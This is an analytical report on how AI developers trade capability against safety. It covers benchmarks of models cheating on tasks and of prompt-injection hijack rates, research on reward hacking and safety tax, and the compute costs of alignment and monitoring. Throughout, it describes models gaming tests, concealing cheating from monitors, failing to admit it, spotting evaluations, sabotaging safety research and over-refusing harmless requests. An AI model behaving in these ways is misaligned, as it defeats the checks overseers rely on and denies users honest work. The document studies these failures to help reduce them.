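Differences in RL are a more plausible explanation. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 exploited flaws in its tasks 56% more often than V3, the model DeepSeek had trained it from. Six commercial models also cheated more when set to reason at length than when set to reason briefly, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. A developer could therefore rank lower because it used more RL or because its model reasons longer by default.

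The model a developer starts with also affects how often it cheats after RL. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were much more likely than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to cheat on new problems as well. So two developers could make the same mistake in their graders, put the same effort into correcting it, and still release models with quite different rates of cheating. Applying this to Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash would require knowing how much RL each received and on what tasks, details that developers mostly keep private.

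### A second ranking

A ranking might also reflect the test more than the models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has a rival benchmark, CheatBench, which counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Its researchers became interested in the problem when agents doing freelance jobs tried shortcuts such as faking a 3D rendering with an image generator. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 11% for Opus 5.5. The next lowest was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%.

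Any OpenAI model in the CheatBench comparison must have scored 39% or worse, whereas OpenAI models took the first four places in Gray Swan's. GPT-6.2 may have come out too late for CheatBench. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and if the Center for AI Safety included it, its cheating rate varies greatly with the shortcuts the tester offers. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is therefore doubtful.

The positions of Anthropic and xAI are more stable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested an older generation of models in eight different settings, such as a sales assistant with a quota to meet, and again Grok cheated most and Claude least. Three groups of testers with different tasks are unlikely to have favoured the same developer by accident, so the difference probably comes from how these companies train their models.

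A model with a low score could still be cheating in ways that are harder to see. One commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* suspects this of Anthropic's models, and points out that outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic trains directly against the behaviour. The commenter's main evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, where Claude Mythos Preview also cheated often, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 did so roughly one and a half to two times as much. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) reports that every model in those tests attempted to cheat. The models often didn't mention it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. UK AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases.

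All of those models predate the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table, so the objection doesn't show that the new rates are wrong. However, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 readily identify scenarios as possible tests, which could make them look better than they are in an outsider's scenarios as easily as in their developers' own.

Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, says that customers of the worse models can sometimes manage the cheating with instructions such as "Do your own work". Instructions worked less well in METR's tests of o3. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which o3 cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

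### Google's lead against prompt injection

Models rank very differently on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which measures how often an attacker can hijack a model within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the lowest rates for Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

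Google's models from the same generation therefore do best on one fault and rank in the middle on the other. A general shortage of money, skill or time would probably affect both. It seems more likely that Google focused on one problem first or found it easier to fix.

Training a model to resist hijacking might be easier because a developer can write thousands of attacks and check mechanically whether the model obeyed the hidden instruction. The model also loses no points for ignoring an attack. Cheating is harder to detect because the shortcut passes the test, and removing it may lower a score. That fits the benchmark explanation. But a company whose assistant reads people's email has good reason to fear a hijacking more than a gamed coding test, so Google may simply have judged the cheating more tolerable, as OpenAI seems to have judged Sol's overreach.

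This argument applies to Gemini 4. It doesn't establish that Google made the same trade with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### No fault reported, or no fault found

Much of the evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. A developer that publishes no cheating rate may have tested its model and found no cheating, but it may also have found a lot and not disclosed it, or never tested for it. A missing rate therefore should not be counted as a finding of no cheating.

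Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro compared each model with its predecessor on matters such as harmful content, tone and needless refusals, and summarised tests for dangerous capabilities. They gave no rate of cheating on tasks. The best sign of a fix at Google comes from Gray Swan, which used the same test for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models and found that the rate fell steeply. But its figures can't show whether Google knew about the fault in September or what it changed afterwards. Some of the fall may also come from comparing different kinds of product, since Gemini 4 Neon isn't a new edition of the Flash model.

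xAI did publish measurements of a neighbouring fault. Its card for Grok 4 (2025) reported that the model made dishonest statements 43% of the time in a test that pressures models to lie. In the card for Grok 4.1, three months later, the rate for the reasoning version was 49%, and the rate of sycophancy had gone from 7% to 19%. xAI knew of the fault, repeated the test, got a worse result and released the model. That is a documented regression, though neither test involves cheating on a task, so the cards give no baseline for the 50.9% that Gray Swan found in Grok 4.7.

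The Chinese developers write openly about reward hacking, but treat it as an engineering problem to solve during training. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 (2025) explains that the company avoided learned graders for its reasoning tasks because a model can exploit them in a large RL run, and replacing an exploited grader would need more training resources and complicate the whole process. Developers rarely cite cost as a reason for a decision about reward hacking, and in this case it led DeepSeek to choose graders that are harder to fool. The company still needed a learned grader for general helpfulness. The version of the report published in *Nature* says that DeepSeek used this grader only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final RL stage, because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore stopped early, as Gao and colleagues' curve implies a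 developer should.

R1 nevertheless exploited loopholes in its tasks more often than V3 did in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. DeepSeek had guarded against a model gaming a learned grader, but an ordinary program that checks answers also has loopholes.

Moonshot tackled some of those loopholes by changing the tasks. For Kimi k1.5 (2025), it had a model guess the answer to each problem up to eight times without any reasoning, and dropped the problem if any guess was right, since a lucky guess would have earned the same reward as a solution. This takes almost no compute and needs no extra training stage. For Kimi K2, also in 2025, Moonshot gave its learned grader written rules meant to prevent reward hacking, such as a ban on opening with praise for the user. It warned that the rules might favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

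Z.ai comes closest to reporting that it looked for a problem and found none. In its GLM-4.5 report (2025), it says it saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly the first 1,000 steps of one RL run, which trained the model to follow instructions. Z.ai based this on a separate benchmark, where the score kept rising along with the reward. That is a sensible check for over-optimization against the run's grader, but it would not reveal an agent that deletes another team's files to free up space.

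None of these reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai gives the finished model's rate of cheating in agent work, so they can't document a fix as OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards can. They do suggest that the companies had heard of the problem.

Open-weight developers also have less to lose from leaving such behavior in a model. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it has to deal with the deleted files itself, and the developer may never hear about them. In the release inequality, this reduces both the harm the developer pays for and the business it loses. Kolter argues that someone who hosts such a model wants to know that it has reasonable alignment by default. The host can also add an alignment stage, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. Nvidia began offering help with this the same day Gray Swan launched its tracker. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench combines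 tests with targeted post-training and lets developers measure what the training achieved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. If that works, it could shift the cost of the extra stage from the developer to its users, or let many developers share one remedy.

### What Moonshot gave up in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has shown that it will give up some capability to reduce the risk of misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% and doubled its failure rate.

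Moonshot could give up nearly ten points and still advertise a huge improvement because the previous model had scored only 33%. Anthropic could do much the same with Opus 4.8.

An open-weight developer has a particular reason to make this trade-off in training. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't monitor what they do with it, patch its system prompt or take it back. The developer's own filters don't cover copies running on other people's computers, so leaving the knowledge out of the model is one of the few protections that still work after download.

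Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so the lost points are the intended protection and not quite a safety tax. A tax would be an unwanted loss elsewhere, for instance in ordinary programming or in finding the security holes in one's own code, which the two hacking scores don't measure. They also don't directly measure whether the model games its tests. Moonshot accepted a visible loss to make its model less useful to criminals, but the same model still followed an attacker's hidden instructions in most of Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests.

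## Experiments on what an added stage costs and whether it works

Moonshot removed a skill on purpose, but most alignment stages are supposed to leave a model's skills intact. Researchers can check this by testing the same model before and after the stage. Companies rarely publish that comparison because they change so much else between releases. Since 2025, researchers outside the big developers have run it on open models.

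### The price of teaching a model to refuse

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows a simplified version of DeepSeek's training order for R1. The first stage turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, and the second teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues only had to carry out the second stage because they downloaded three finished reasoning models, which other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, going through the set five times. For their main model, s1.1-32B, this took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips.

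The researchers compared two sets of training examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning before the refusal. To measure harm, the researchers asked each model 1,000 new questions and counted the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used two mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

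If *J* is a model's average score on reasoning tests, safety training changes it by

*Δ* = *J*(after) − *J*(before)

and the safety tax is the size of the loss when *Δ* is negative. For s1.1-32B, the results were:

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
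| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the model's accuracy by 23 points and made it far more likely to give harmful answers. SafeChain halved the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training.

Results for the other two models show how much the loss of accuracy depends on the pairing of model and examples. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, though it also removed few of the harmful answers (from 50.7% to 42.1%). It lowered the score of the third model, LIMO-32B, by 8 points and made it no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little accuracy because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled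 the reasoning it already produced.

The harm measure is also rather crude. One of the questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish, and supplying it counts as a harmful answer. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B still answered that question but gave the wrong word.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method on the suspicion about DeepSeek. Before training, they had the model rewrite the reasoning and refusal in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. Then they fine-tuned the model as usual.

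They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of Huang and colleagues' main model, with DirectRefusal and two other sets of safety examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning after the original examples | Reasoning after the rewritten ones | Tax that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 9.1 points |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 13.7 points |
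| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 15.5 points |

Rewriting the examples hardly affected safety. The model gave safe responses to at least 96% of harmful requests with every set, compared with 38% before any safety training. So most of the points lost with DirectRefusal came from the wording of the examples, which a developer can change cheaply. But the model still lost 9 points with the best set, and a developer whose model lost that much on its main benchmarks would probably cancel the release.

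A second experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers mixed rewritten and original examples, the model kept more of its reasoning ability as the rewritten share grew. Ten examples were also enough to produce effective refusals. That suggests the model already had the ability to refuse and needed little training to use it, in which case much of the damage from 1,000 examples was unnecessary.

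### Stopping safety training from working against reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, replaced most of the imitation with RL. After a brief warm-up on 100 examples, the model answered harmful requests and another language model graded each attempt on four points:

- whether the reasoning assessed the danger of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer were both free of harmful content
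- whether the answer agreed with the reasoning
- whether the refusal offered something useful instead

The model practised mathematics, coding and general questions in the same run, so each step of training had two aims that could conflict. Training software represents each aim as a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust the model. Let *s* be the direction that most improves safety and *r* the direction that most improves reasoning. If their inner product *s*·*r* is negative, a step towards safety is also a step away from reasoning. In that case Sun and colleagues replaced *s* with

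*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

which removes exactly the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning. Take a model with only two adjustable numbers, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−3, 4). The inner product is −3, so the corrected step is (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). The new step no longer pushes reasoning backwards, but it is a fifth shorter, so some of the safety signal has gone. To limit that loss, the method also favours practice problems whose gradients conflict least with safety.

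The correction is guaranteed not to harm reasoning only when steps are very small. In practice, steps have a finite size, and the remaining damage can build up with the square of that size. Still, the measured loss of general ability was close to zero in three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, based on the average of five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Change in general ability |
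|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% | 82.7% | +1.45 points |
| 7 billion | 44.0% | 92.8% | −0.68 points |
| 14 billion | 65.8% | 94.3% | +0.49 points |

Some individual losses were larger than the averages. The 7-billion model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and many customers buy reasoning models for coding. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1, the only model in these experiments close in size to a commercial one. It lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they reported no mathematics or coding scores for it.

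Some of the benefit came from the extra practice on general problems. When the researchers left those problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model's coding score dropped to 30.1%. Leaving out only the gradient correction lowered the coding score by about 1 point and the mathematics score by 2.5. A developer could therefore avoid much of the capability loss with the older and simpler method of mixing ordinary work into the safety stage, as Tsoy's economic model assumes.

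Reasoning scores also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. At first, the trained 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 5% before the added stage. Including harmless requests in the training reduced this to 22% but lowered the safety score by about 3 points. Customers would notice a model that refuses one in five such requests, even if its mathematics hadn't declined. OpenAI may have had a less visible form of the same problem, if excessive caution explains why GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research.

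None of these experiments trained a model to stop cheating. Refusal is a simple response to a recognisable kind of question, and most of a developer's capability tests don't require it. Not cheating is harder, because the model must keep solving difficult problems, or admit that it can't, in the same tasks where a shortcut used to earn the reward. Training this could reduce capability more than training refusal does, or not reduce it at all if honest work replaces the shortcuts.

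### The price of training against cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an arithmetic game. Given the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 27, for example, the model should write (2 + 7) × 3. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can also earn the reward by changing the target or disabling the test. The researchers separately checked whether each expression was right and did not use the results in training.

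The researchers first fine-tuned several models on 15,599 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini cheated by giving up on the arithmetic and altering the test. RL then raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's cheating rate to 96%. The same model did not learn to cheat at all when the researchers went straight to RL without the fine-tuning.

This may also explain why Olmo 3 had the smallest increase (32%) among the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared before and after RL. The pre-RL version had already learned from reasoning written by two RL-trained models, so it may have picked up some of the behavior from them.

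Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on the Qwen model. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest success varied widely.

| Remedy | What the developer must be able to do | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheating examples before RL | Check every worked example once | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalise cheating during RL | Detect an edited file in each attempt | Recovers and keeps improving |
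| Tell the model to exploit the loophole in training, then drop the instruction | Write a prompt | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Forbid tampering, mild wording | Write a prompt | About 40% |
| Forbid tampering, strict wording | Write a prompt | Falls to zero |

The two best remedies did not visibly reduce the model's capability. Cheating had been displacing arithmetic, so a model that stopped cheating got better at the real task. The remedy that took the least effort, a strict warning, did by far the most damage to capability and destroyed the model's arithmetic. This result is odd and may be a quirk of one small model, but it is a good reason to retest ability after even a trivial change to training.

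The cheating model passed the tests at least 96% of the time, whereas the model repaired with the best remedy solved about 78% of the problems. A developer that saw only the test results would have counted the repair as a loss of about 18 points, even though the model had earned all of those points by cheating. Some of what developers regard as a safety tax could be this kind of loss.

Cheating is hardest to deter on hard problems because honest attempts at them usually fail. In this experiment, an honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned nothing, and a detected cheat earned 1 − *p*, where *p* was the size of the penalty. A model that can solve a problem with probability *q* expects *q* points from honest work and 1 − *p* from detected cheating. Even with the largest penalty, 0.75, cheating has a higher expected score on any problem the model solves less than a quarter of the time.

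The larger penalties worked better, and the improvement carried over to ordinary programming. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and from 14% to 3% on a harder set.

### When the detector can be wrong

Every cheat in the arithmetic game leaves an edited file, so a simple file comparison catches them all. Developers usually have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied that case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and repeating each experiment ten times. They gave the model coding problems with a loophole in the grading and subtracted reward whenever a detector reported cheating.

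Most of the runs still ended in cheating. As METR had warned, penalising visible signs of cheating can hide it instead of removing it. The remedy also held back the model's honest coding, which finished only slightly better than before the run with one type of detector and slightly worse with the other. Training without the loophole had improved it much more.

A detector's accuracy before the run was a poor guide to its value during the run. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as, and sometimes better than, real detectors that had scored the same or higher. With the 90% version, they estimate that an honest attempt would earn more on average than cheating, about 1.25 points compared with 0.8. Real detectors don't err at random, so a developer that approved one after testing it on a fixed set of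 examples could badly overestimate the protection.

Better designs reduced cheating considerably. A detector trained on cheats from three earlier runs of the same task suppressed the cheating, but it stayed fully reliable only when the researchers repeated those same three runs. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, which is consistent with how the penalties work, since honest work is rewarded more often on easy problems. In two other tasks, answering patients' questions and writing biographies, some of the improved designs returned cheating to its level before training.

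*SimHack* (2026) chooses problems more deliberately. It predicts before a run begins when cheating will occur in at least half of the attempts and which problems will contribute most. Choosing lower-risk problems delayed the cheating and improved honest performance. Delaying the cheating can be enough if the developer stops the run before then.

The most promising result on both counts comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*. Its method leaves the grader and the tasks unchanged, and penalises the model for changing how it processes the request but not for changing its answer. On three tasks, cheating stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and honest accuracy was the same or better. If this holds in large models, a developer could prevent much of the cheating without finding every loophole first. But the developer would have to apply the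 penalty from the start of an RL run, so the method does not help one that discovers the fault in a finished model.

### Tuning a faulty run

Before adding a stage, a developer might try adjusting the RL run that causes the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with small text games. In one, a boat should complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also collect points by going back and forth over a single arrow. The training uses these points, while a hidden score measures progress round the track. In a test without extra training, GPT-5-mini noticed in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, and kept doing it.

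The researchers then trained Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on the game. Before training, the models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 visible points but almost no hidden ones. Honest laps would have earned around 50. In a second game, the models learned to take a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several adjustments:

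- A finer method of crediting individual moves changed nothing.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the short cut but didn't prevent it.
- A longer record of past moves didn't help the model notice that it was repeating itself.
- A little more randomness had no effect on the cheating, and ten times as much made the output incoherent.

The failure follows from the formula for DeepSeek's algorithm, which compares attempts within a group, of four here. If none of the four completes a lap, the algorithm never gives honest sailing a positive weight, however carefully the software divides up the credit. The models were good enough to find the nearest points immediately, so they stopped exploring before trying anything better.

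These results can be overread. All the adjustments left the faulty reward in place, so the study suggests that a developer can't make up for a bad grader by tuning, but it gives no reason to think that repairing the grader would fail. The models also had to work out the goal themselves. When the researchers told a much larger Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version of that model scored 48 without being told.

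That last result seems to conflict with the finding that RL makes models cheat more, but a second comparison supports that finding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, an RL-trained relative, the same tool-use tasks, and R1-Zero cheated substantially more. Reasoning training probably both helps a model understand what people want from a task and rewards it for passing checks. Which effect dominates will depend on how many of those checks the developer left open to cheating.

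One game also shows that a good score can be misleading. It tests whether an agent avoids a tile, marked "I", that may interrupt and shut it down. The large reasoning model earned a nearly perfect hidden score by walking straight onto the tile, which looked like acceptance of human control. But the model had mistaken the "I" for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

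### Alignment training before and after the cheating

A developer could also teach good conduct before RL and hope that it lasts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. The researchers first trained the model to have a particular character, based on either assigned rules or a set of values, and then ran RL on coding tasks with loopholes. The model still cheated when it was later given impossible coding tasks.

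*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a way to prevent emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to cheat in training sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. One theory is that these models come to see themselves as badly behaved. The researchers therefore trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting a test as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then used RL to train it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

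Adding safety training after RL is closer to what a developer would do shortly before a launch. The blogger thezvi's post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an experiment on this that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model had learned to cheat in RL and had become more widely misaligned, to the point of sabotaging safety research. Further safety training made it behave well in chat, but in more complex work it remained misaligned and continued the sabotage.

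This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to fix a model late, because a developer that checked the added stage only with ordinary conversations would conclude that it had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a milder version of the same split, behaving better than GPT-5.5 in chat but worse in coding. The two cases may have different causes, but both suggest that an alignment stage and its tests need to include long agent tasks.

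Anthropic also found that removing examples of cheating from the training set didn't help, apparently because the remaining material still produced the effect. The same measure had worked best for Khalifa and colleagues. They removed cheats written by another model before their own model had learned anything from them, and they could identify every one. Anthropic removed examples of its own model's cheating, after priming that model with information about the possible cheats. Anthropic did succeed when it made sure that the training tasks had no usable loopholes, and Helff and colleagues found the same in their experiment with the trains.

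Developers can sometimes reduce cheating without any training by giving the model an honest alternative. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, Grok invented an answer 7% of the time when the task file was empty, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. A similar instruction was less effective in coding. Across all the impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by the models from OpenAI and xAI but had little effect on the others, some of which cheated slightly more.

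### A small tax and an uncertain remedy

The severe losses in capability seen in 2025 came from crude examples, and later methods have removed most or nearly all of the loss. When researchers could reliably identify cheating and trained directly against it, models generally got better at doing tasks honestly. The commercial record is consistent with this, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and better behaved than Sol. Opus 4.8 is a partial exception, because its business skills were weaker after Anthropic removed a training component. Lost capability therefore seems a weak reason, in general, to leave out an alignment stage, though a developer couldn't have been sure of that in early 2025.

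The doubts about whether a stage would work are more serious. In the invented example of the release decision, a developer with demanding customers would save $170 million if an extra stage worked, and the stage cost $80 million, including $15 million in lost capability. Without that loss, the stage would cost $65 million and be worth adding if its chance of working were above 38%, rather than 47%. A simple penalty that fails in most runs could fall below both thresholds. A repaired grader would probably exceed both, but repeating the RL run takes weeks, which brings back the cost of delay.

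The results may be too pessimistic for large developers, which have better detectors, far more varied training tasks and dedicated staff. They may also be too optimistic, because Qwen3-4B is much less able to evade a detector than a model like Astra. Wong and colleagues could run every remedy ten times to see how often it worked, but a company training its largest model may be able to afford only one attempt. It would have to decide whether to delay the launch without knowing whether that attempt would work.

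## The compute bill for extra training and checking

Computing costs partly determine how many times a company can afford to try to fix a fault in a model. An extra alignment stage can occupy chips for days or weeks, and the developer then has to test the new version before approving it. If the fault remains, the developer may have to monitor the model for as long as people use it. Researchers who wanted the same chips for experiments also have to wait. The developer pays for training and testing once per version and for monitoring every day, but the delay to experiments doesn't appear in its accounts.

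### How much computing a training stage uses

The largest developers rarely publish the size of their RL runs, so most measurements come from open models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the chip-hours for each stage of Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. *EngGPT2* (2026), *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) give figures for three smaller projects. The teams used different chips, so each stage's share of the total is easier to compare than its chip-hours.

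| Model | Stage | Chip-hours | Share of the team's final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32-billion reasoning model | Preference tuning and RL | 96,561 | 8% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | About 4,000 | 1.6% |
| Indic-first model | RL | 763 | 1.4% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | RL | 1,697 | 84% |

RL dominates the Cantonese project because its team started from models that others had pretrained. A commercial developer that reuses an old base model is in a similar position. According to the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and got its gains from larger RL runs.

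The share is probably well above 8% in today's commercial models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so this trend is only weak evidence about them. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pretrain the base model.

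Most of the compute in an RL run goes to producing attempts rather than learning from them. Olmo 3's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time until more attempts were ready. Producing the attempts used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's own post-training. Grading can take very little time. In one early stage of the Cantonese project, the grader ran for about 11 seconds in total over 150 training steps. A stricter grading program of the kind Helff and colleagues tested would therefore add little to the compute needed for a new run. Most of that compute would go to producing all the attempts again.

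A corrective stage can use very little compute. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London applied to an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters to bring it closer to their own values. It took 210 chip-hours. The final training of their main model, also called Thomson, took 87,842 hours on the same kind of chip and cost under $450,000. At that rate, the corrective stage cost about $1,100.

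The correction raised the model's political neutrality score from 51.5% to 85.3% and hardly changed its average over all the benchmarks. But its robustness score fell from 66.7% to 42.2%, and its adversarial testing score fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. A team that had checked only neutrality would have considered the correction a complete success. When training takes this little compute, checking what else it changed can easily take more compute than the training did.

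### Testing the new version

OpenAI has published one of the few figures for the compute used to check a commercial model. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search continues after release, and OpenAI reproduces each jailbreak that people report, fixes the weakness and tests again.

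A developer has to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. For Astra, OpenAI checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. A developer that added a late alignment stage would presumably have to repeat many of these checks, though perhaps not the whole jailbreak search.

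Deployment simulation adds to the bill, because OpenAI has to run the tool simulator and the monitor as well as the new model. OpenAI gives no price for it. If replaying each of the 54,218 tasks in the Astra comparison cost $5 per model, which is only a guess, running them with both models would have cost about $540,000.

Outside testers complain of having too little time with new models, and they also face rising costs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that larger security tests use so much compute that some are becoming unaffordable. Some costs are unrelated to compute. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

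### Monitoring a released model

When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. It said this came at "significant compute cost" but gave no figure.

Monitoring costs rise with use, so they can exceed the cost of corrective training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for serving paying customers at $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $400 million a month. A monitor that added 2% to that bill would cost roughly $8 million a month. If a small stage of corrective training made the monitor unnecessary, a developer could recover the cost of the training within weeks.

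Extra alignment training probably wouldn't reduce a developer's spending on monitoring. Astra was better aligned than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, yet OpenAI monitored Astra more broadly. OpenAI regards training as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer that also shows where to improve the training. A developer that thinks this way will run the monitor whether or not it adds more alignment training, so the possible saving gives it little reason to train for longer.

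### Experiments that have to wait

Final training runs use a small part of developers' research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared estimates for three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute bill in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's in a year ending in mid-2025, and 22.6% of MiniMax's in a slightly later year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

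These proportions can support either side of the argument, because a developer with so much experimental work has plenty of chips it could move to an urgent repair, but the repair may also need many experiments before anyone can run it. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 project, and between 91% and 93% of those for RL. Each hour of a final RL run came with at least ten hours of trials, failures and comparisons. In the Cantonese project, failed attempts accounted for nearly a third of the RL hours. The Thomson team estimates its total development cost at about $40 million, including staff and partnerships, which is nearly 90 times the cost of its final training run.

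A large company can spread this work over several models and reuse methods it already has. The extra experiments matter most when the fault is new. The compute then goes to searching for a fix, so the compute explanation overlaps with the explanation that nobody knows a reliable one.

### Pricing a repair

OpenAI's search used 700,000 A100-hours, equivalent to roughly 219,000 H100-hours based on peak speeds of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an A100 and 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 prices for October 2026, $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertised offers. At those prices, the search would cost between $600,000 and $775,000. At the $1.50 an hour that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes for an A100, it would cost slightly over $1 million.

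That is more than twice the H100-hours that the Olmo 3 team used for the reasoning model's preference tuning and RL, but very little for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for research and training. That half could have run the whole search in 15 minutes.

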